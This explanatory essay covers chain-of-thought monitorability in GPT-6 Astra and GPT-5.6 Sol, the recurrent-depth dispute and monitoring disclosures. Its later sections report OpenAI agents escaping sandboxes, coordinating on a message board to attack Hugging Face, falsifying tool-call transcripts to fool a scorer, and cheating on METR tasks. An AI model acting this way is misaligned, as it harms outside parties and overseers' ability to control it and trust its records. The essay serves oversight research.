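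Monitors make some mistakes in these tests that are specific to code. On Impossible Coding Tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged honest attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, because they contained temporary hacks that the model had later removed. Programmers routinely try something, run it and undo it, so the monitor has to identify which code remains in the final version. In Confirmation Consent, the monitor sometimes misjudged whether approval came before or after the code ran. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought could also miss an approval if the user gave it in a later message. Because it sees only the chain of thought, it also can't reliably distinguish a real code run from an invented one.

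### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This production system uses full-context monitoring and requires significant computing power.

The system card compares the two models on the tests above:

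| Monitor | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at long lengths |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Full context | Lower at most lengths of output |

Reading the reasoning as well as the actions helps monitors less for Astra at most lengths, because their performance was higher with actions alone and lower with both.

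Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on SHADE-Arena, Impossible Coding Tasks and one set of health questions. The decrease can still make oversight harder, because an equal-length comparison may set Astra at high effort against Sol at lower effort, whereas an overseer has to work with whatever Astra writes at the effort the customer chose.

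The length of Astra's reasoning doesn't fully explain its scores. On two tests, Destructive Actions and a set of health questions that include the patient's opinion, it scored lower even when its reasoning was long. The researchers' change had influenced its answers, but its chain of thought gave seemingly independent reasons. In short attempts at Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this difference in wording is necessarily deliberate, and it attributes most of the gap in scores there to the monitor's threshold for treating an attempt as suspicious. But the wording illustrates why monitors that read prose can judge similar code differently.

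The improvement in action-only monitoring is partly real. On two sets of questions, Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers the information that had influenced them. On SHADE-Arena, however, it scored better only because it hid its violations less skillfully, and on the other two tests that involve code, OpenAI doesn't consider the improvement meaningful.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. For example, Sol's lower action-only score on Confirmation Consent comes from two missed cases. OpenAI reports a result for an outcome test if it has at least three positive cases. With only three, a single miss lowers the g-mean² by a third.

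Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor, and it may have been better at following the style of reasoning in its own trajectories. Repeating the comparison with a monitor from another developer would show how much of Astra's lower score comes from this.

AISI's results are consistent with OpenAI's, although none of AISI's tests involved tools. One test looked at the competition problems a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, and measured how long those problems take people. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, but AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and considers it undesirable, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also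 be able to hide something in it. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a task with many steps, which would matter for any model that runs code repeatedly.

Some models can evade monitors when told to, and Astra does so more successfully than Sol. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, however, monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra a programming task and told it to secretly work on mathematics problems that take 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. A full-context monitor detected the mathematics every time, but it was set up to look for unrelated mathematics, which is easier than watching for misbehavior in general.

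Lower monitorability also makes favorable results harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff that had involved at least one tool call, and had Astra and Sol each generate the last turn. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehavior and 73 of Sol's. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that OpenAI is relying on monitoring for evidence that Astra is well aligned just as monitoring becomes less effective. Missed cases could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because serious misbehavior here means actions like deleting cloud data without permission, which usually appear in the tool calls. Missed cases could still explain part of the difference.

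### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. This design sends the input through some layers repeatedly instead of once, so the model does more computation per token without generating extra text. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who considers the reaction overblown, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, giving it the effective depth of a 44-layer model.

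Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. In the same article, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He said that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation."

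OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4." If so, Astra still relies mostly on written reasoning for long problems. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows about 1,000 passes through the model in sequence, while the loop at most doubles the depth of each pass relative to GPT-4. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the news "very bad if true," but after Pachocki's reply he wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

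Other critics worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. A model that looped a hundred times per token could do far more hidden reasoning. TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the dispute co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers. It describes monitoring as promising but imperfect, since some misbehavior goes unnoticed.

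Recurrent depth may not have caused Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and the position paper's first author, attributes the decrease in monitorability to greater intelligence. He has found that, across a few generations of models, controllability is strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

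That correlation can't rule out recurrent depth, because we would also expect both abilities to rise if the loop helped Astra solve more problems without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to follow from the general trend in capabilities. It also notes that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in earlier OpenAI research but increased it in Astra. OpenAI itself reports this reversal, which suggests that something about the model or its training changed but doesn't show what changed.

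Results from other companies are mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but no more able to control its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length. Anthropic found that, with its most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview. If greater intelligence always improved this ability as much as in the earlier result, these companies should have seen larger increases, but this is weak evidence because the tests and models differ. A much better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the loop.

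Pachocki has also suggested a cause that directly involves code. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that the LessWrong post quotes, he writes that models' reasoning is "increasingly blended" with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Developers have reason not to reward or punish the content of a chain of thought, because punishing bad intentions can teach a model to hide them. But they have to supervise code and messages, which affect the outside world. If a model does part of its reasoning in comments, programs and messages, that supervision also shapes its reasoning, even when the developer doesn't reward or punish the chain of thought.

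A code interpreter could plausibly reduce monitorability in this way, but this is still a hypothesis. Reasoning that moves from the chain of thought into a program is hidden from a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, but it remains available to one that reads the code.

### What developers publish

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five kinds of information about monitorability. They audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and gave all three companies the same ratings:

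| Information | Disclosure by each company |
|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture | Partial |
| Legibility of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Results of several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| Share of harmful behavior that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| How much reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone | Full |

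OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report the last of these with a regular model release. The companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so their figures aren't comparable even with a "full" rating. Most of the results also come from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw chains of thought.

Publishing bad results doesn't guarantee that a company will act on them. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. OpenAI says it won't accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but Gizmodo points out that it hasn't said what that limit is.

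The five proposed disclosures don't separate attempts in which the model could run code from attempts in which it couldn't, so a developer could report all of them without showing whether a code interpreter makes its model easier or harder to monitor.

### An experiment that would isolate the interpreter

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of a code interpreter on monitorability. OpenAI's three monitors have access to different information, but the model they monitor has the same tools each time. Comparing an action-only monitor with a full-context one therefore measures how much reading the model's reasoning helps.

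An experiment on that effect would use one model and one set of problems, and randomly assign each attempt an interpreter, an irrelevant tool, or no tool. The irrelevant tool is included because merely offering a tool can change a model's results, as it seems to have done with the Qwen3 models. One monitor would read only the chain of thought, another only the actions and final answer, and a third the full record. All three would answer the same question, such as whether the model had used a planted answer key, and researchers would check their answers against a log of what the model opened.

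The researchers would have to report results both unadjusted and at equal lengths of reasoning. Code often shortens a model's responses, and shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so an interpreter could lower the chain-of-thought-only score simply because the model writes less. They would also have to account for the possibility that the model cheats less often when it can compute the answer, which would change the mix of cases being monitored.

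Removing the code and output from existing trajectories and showing the edited trajectories to a monitor would take less compute. This would measure how much the monitor learns from the code and output, but not how having an interpreter changes the model's chain of thought.

The main experiment wouldn't need to be very large. With 200 cheating attempts in each group and a monitor that catches about 80% of them, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a 10-point change. An overseer who can read everything would learn the most from comparing full-context monitoring with and without the interpreter, which would show whether the extra evidence in the code makes up for any reasoning the model no longer writes out.

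## Incidents in which models used code to go beyond their task

A model that can only write text can cheat on a test by guessing or by repeating an answer it has memorized. Depending on its sandbox, a model that can run code may also be able to look for the answer on the machine, change the files that determine its score, or contact other computers.

### Calculators and working environments

The earlier loop, which tests $n^2 + 1$ for divisibility by 5, prints 400. In a sandbox that only calculates and prints, a faulty version can at worst return a wrong count or run until the harness stops it. If the sandbox also contains a file of correct answers, a two-line program could read 400 from that file and print it without counting anything.

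In competition mathematics, a model needs code only for calculations such as counting cases or solving equations, so it doesn't need access to a network or the program that marks its answers. Software work requires more than calculation, so an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) usually gets a command line, files it can edit and some way to install software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes such an environment, which the company used for both training and testing. Its tools included a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, and internet access varied with the task.

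A rate of misbehavior measured in a working environment doesn't apply to a model that has only a calculator, because that model can access far less. Good behavior with a calculator is also weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a working environment, since it had no opportunity to misbehave.

A habit learned in training could carry over, though, even if the training tasks had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the internal service that supplied software packages, and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload it. Both tasks were ordinary, but in each, the agent couldn't get a file it needed and its sandbox was connected to a shared service.

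### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it isn't how long the model can keep running.

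GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. METR (2026) reports three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

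METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions revealed information about the hidden tests.

To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Since success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is below 40 hours under the first two rules and above 40 hours under the third.

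None of the rules shows what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and METR says its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

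The two lower estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but it cautions that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

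### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail.

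The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But they could all install software through the same internal service, and some used it to set up a message board and reach the internet. METR found that from July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

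OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI discovered its own involvement on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

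### What the agents were looking for

After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR disagreed with OpenAI's technical report, which describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target program, so they had little need to steal answers.

The agents were more concerned with the scorer. They had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to get around this check. They targeted Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR therefore thinks the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer.

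OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports much of this account. It says that looking up solutions was a primary driver of the attack, but that many agents continued it days after finding the correct flag because of how they reasoned about the scorer. Agents may have had different aims, but METR's explanation better accounts for why those that already had the flag kept going.

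The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it on the first day. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% joined in, although agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

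### Altered transcripts

The agents also tried to change the record of what they had done, so that a scorer reading it would see a legitimate solution. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96, or 7%, in which an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what ran. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but METR can't rule out subtler changes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a log to check whether a program ran. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found altered tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may be referring to different logs. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it couldn't address the discrepancy.

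The agents made little effort to alter their chains of thought, where they often wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. In this incident, the chains of thought therefore helped expose attempts to falsify the record of actions. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would be much harder to investigate.

METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was itself under investigation, and they found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report points out any omissions that were important to its conclusions.

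Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. METR gives a formal start date of June 26, but says it reviewed almost nothing from before July 7. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The main evidence on that is OpenAI's own review, which found that cheating and probing of the environment had increased during training and sometimes earned rewards.

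### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in the same way. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Two weeks later, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

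OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for the review, so success on these transcripts may overstate how well the system would detect a new kind of attack. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as happened in June, when the run continued after an alert.

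### Monitoring, pauses and safety cases

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued while its significance was unclear.

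OpenAI is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and reducing their network access. This addresses the cause more directly than monitoring does, because an agent can't misuse a service it can't reach. But OpenAI had tested the old sandbox too, and the agents got out through vulnerabilities that nobody knew about.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26 and restarted two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Within a month, after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in September.

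Developers could be required to make a safety case before giving a model access to tools. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a mathematics model with a calculator, the argument could be short, since a program with no access to a network or to the marking can do little damage. For an agent with a command line and a package service, the argument would have to cover everything the agent can reach through them.

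The July incident shows how such an argument can fail. A safety case for the ExploitGym runs might have relied on two claims: the agents had no internet access, and they couldn't communicate with one another. One shared service made both claims false. A good safety case would have to show what prevents harm if the sandbox fails, and that those protections don't depend on the component that failed.

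### From 48% to 0%

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported in September that, in its own measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

The fall from 48% to 0% is too large to dismiss, and Astra seems to have learned to stay within bounds in situations like those in the test. However, OpenAI had been expanding its training against the behaviors behind the incident, so the test may show how well Astra learned to avoid those particular behaviors. When OpenAI revised the model's system card on September 9, it added that readers should interpret the absence of failures alongside evidence that Astra can recognize tests and the limits of monitoring.

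Even a very low failure rate can matter when a company runs many agents. The message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face began with a single agent. If 1,000 independent attempts produced no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the 95% standard used earlier. At that rate, about 60 of 20,000 agents would go beyond their target.

Another test gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. TNW reported in September that, in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in these runs. Completing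 an attack takes ability as well as willingness, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill, but it clearly doesn't always stay within its task.

Good behavior can also be hard to interpret. In its June report on Sol, METR found the model's overt cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, raises a similar worry about Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Neither argument shows that Astra is hiding anything, but the 0% result would be more convincing if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

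### How often it happens

One well-documented incident proves that agents can leave their assigned task, coordinate with one another and attack an outside company without being told to, but it can't show how often this happens. The 1,200 agents on the message board were at most 6% of those OpenAI launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. That percentage reflects unusual conditions, since many tasks had no known solution, some agents were allowed far more reasoning than customers' agents, and OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

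The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers aren't 700 independent cases. If the first agent hadn't set up the board, or others hadn't found it, there might have been no attack that week. METR's figure of over 90% participation has the same limitation, since it covers only agents already on the board.

METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Calculating an incident rate from such a list would also require the companies to report how many comparable runs had no incident and what each sandbox allowed the model to do.
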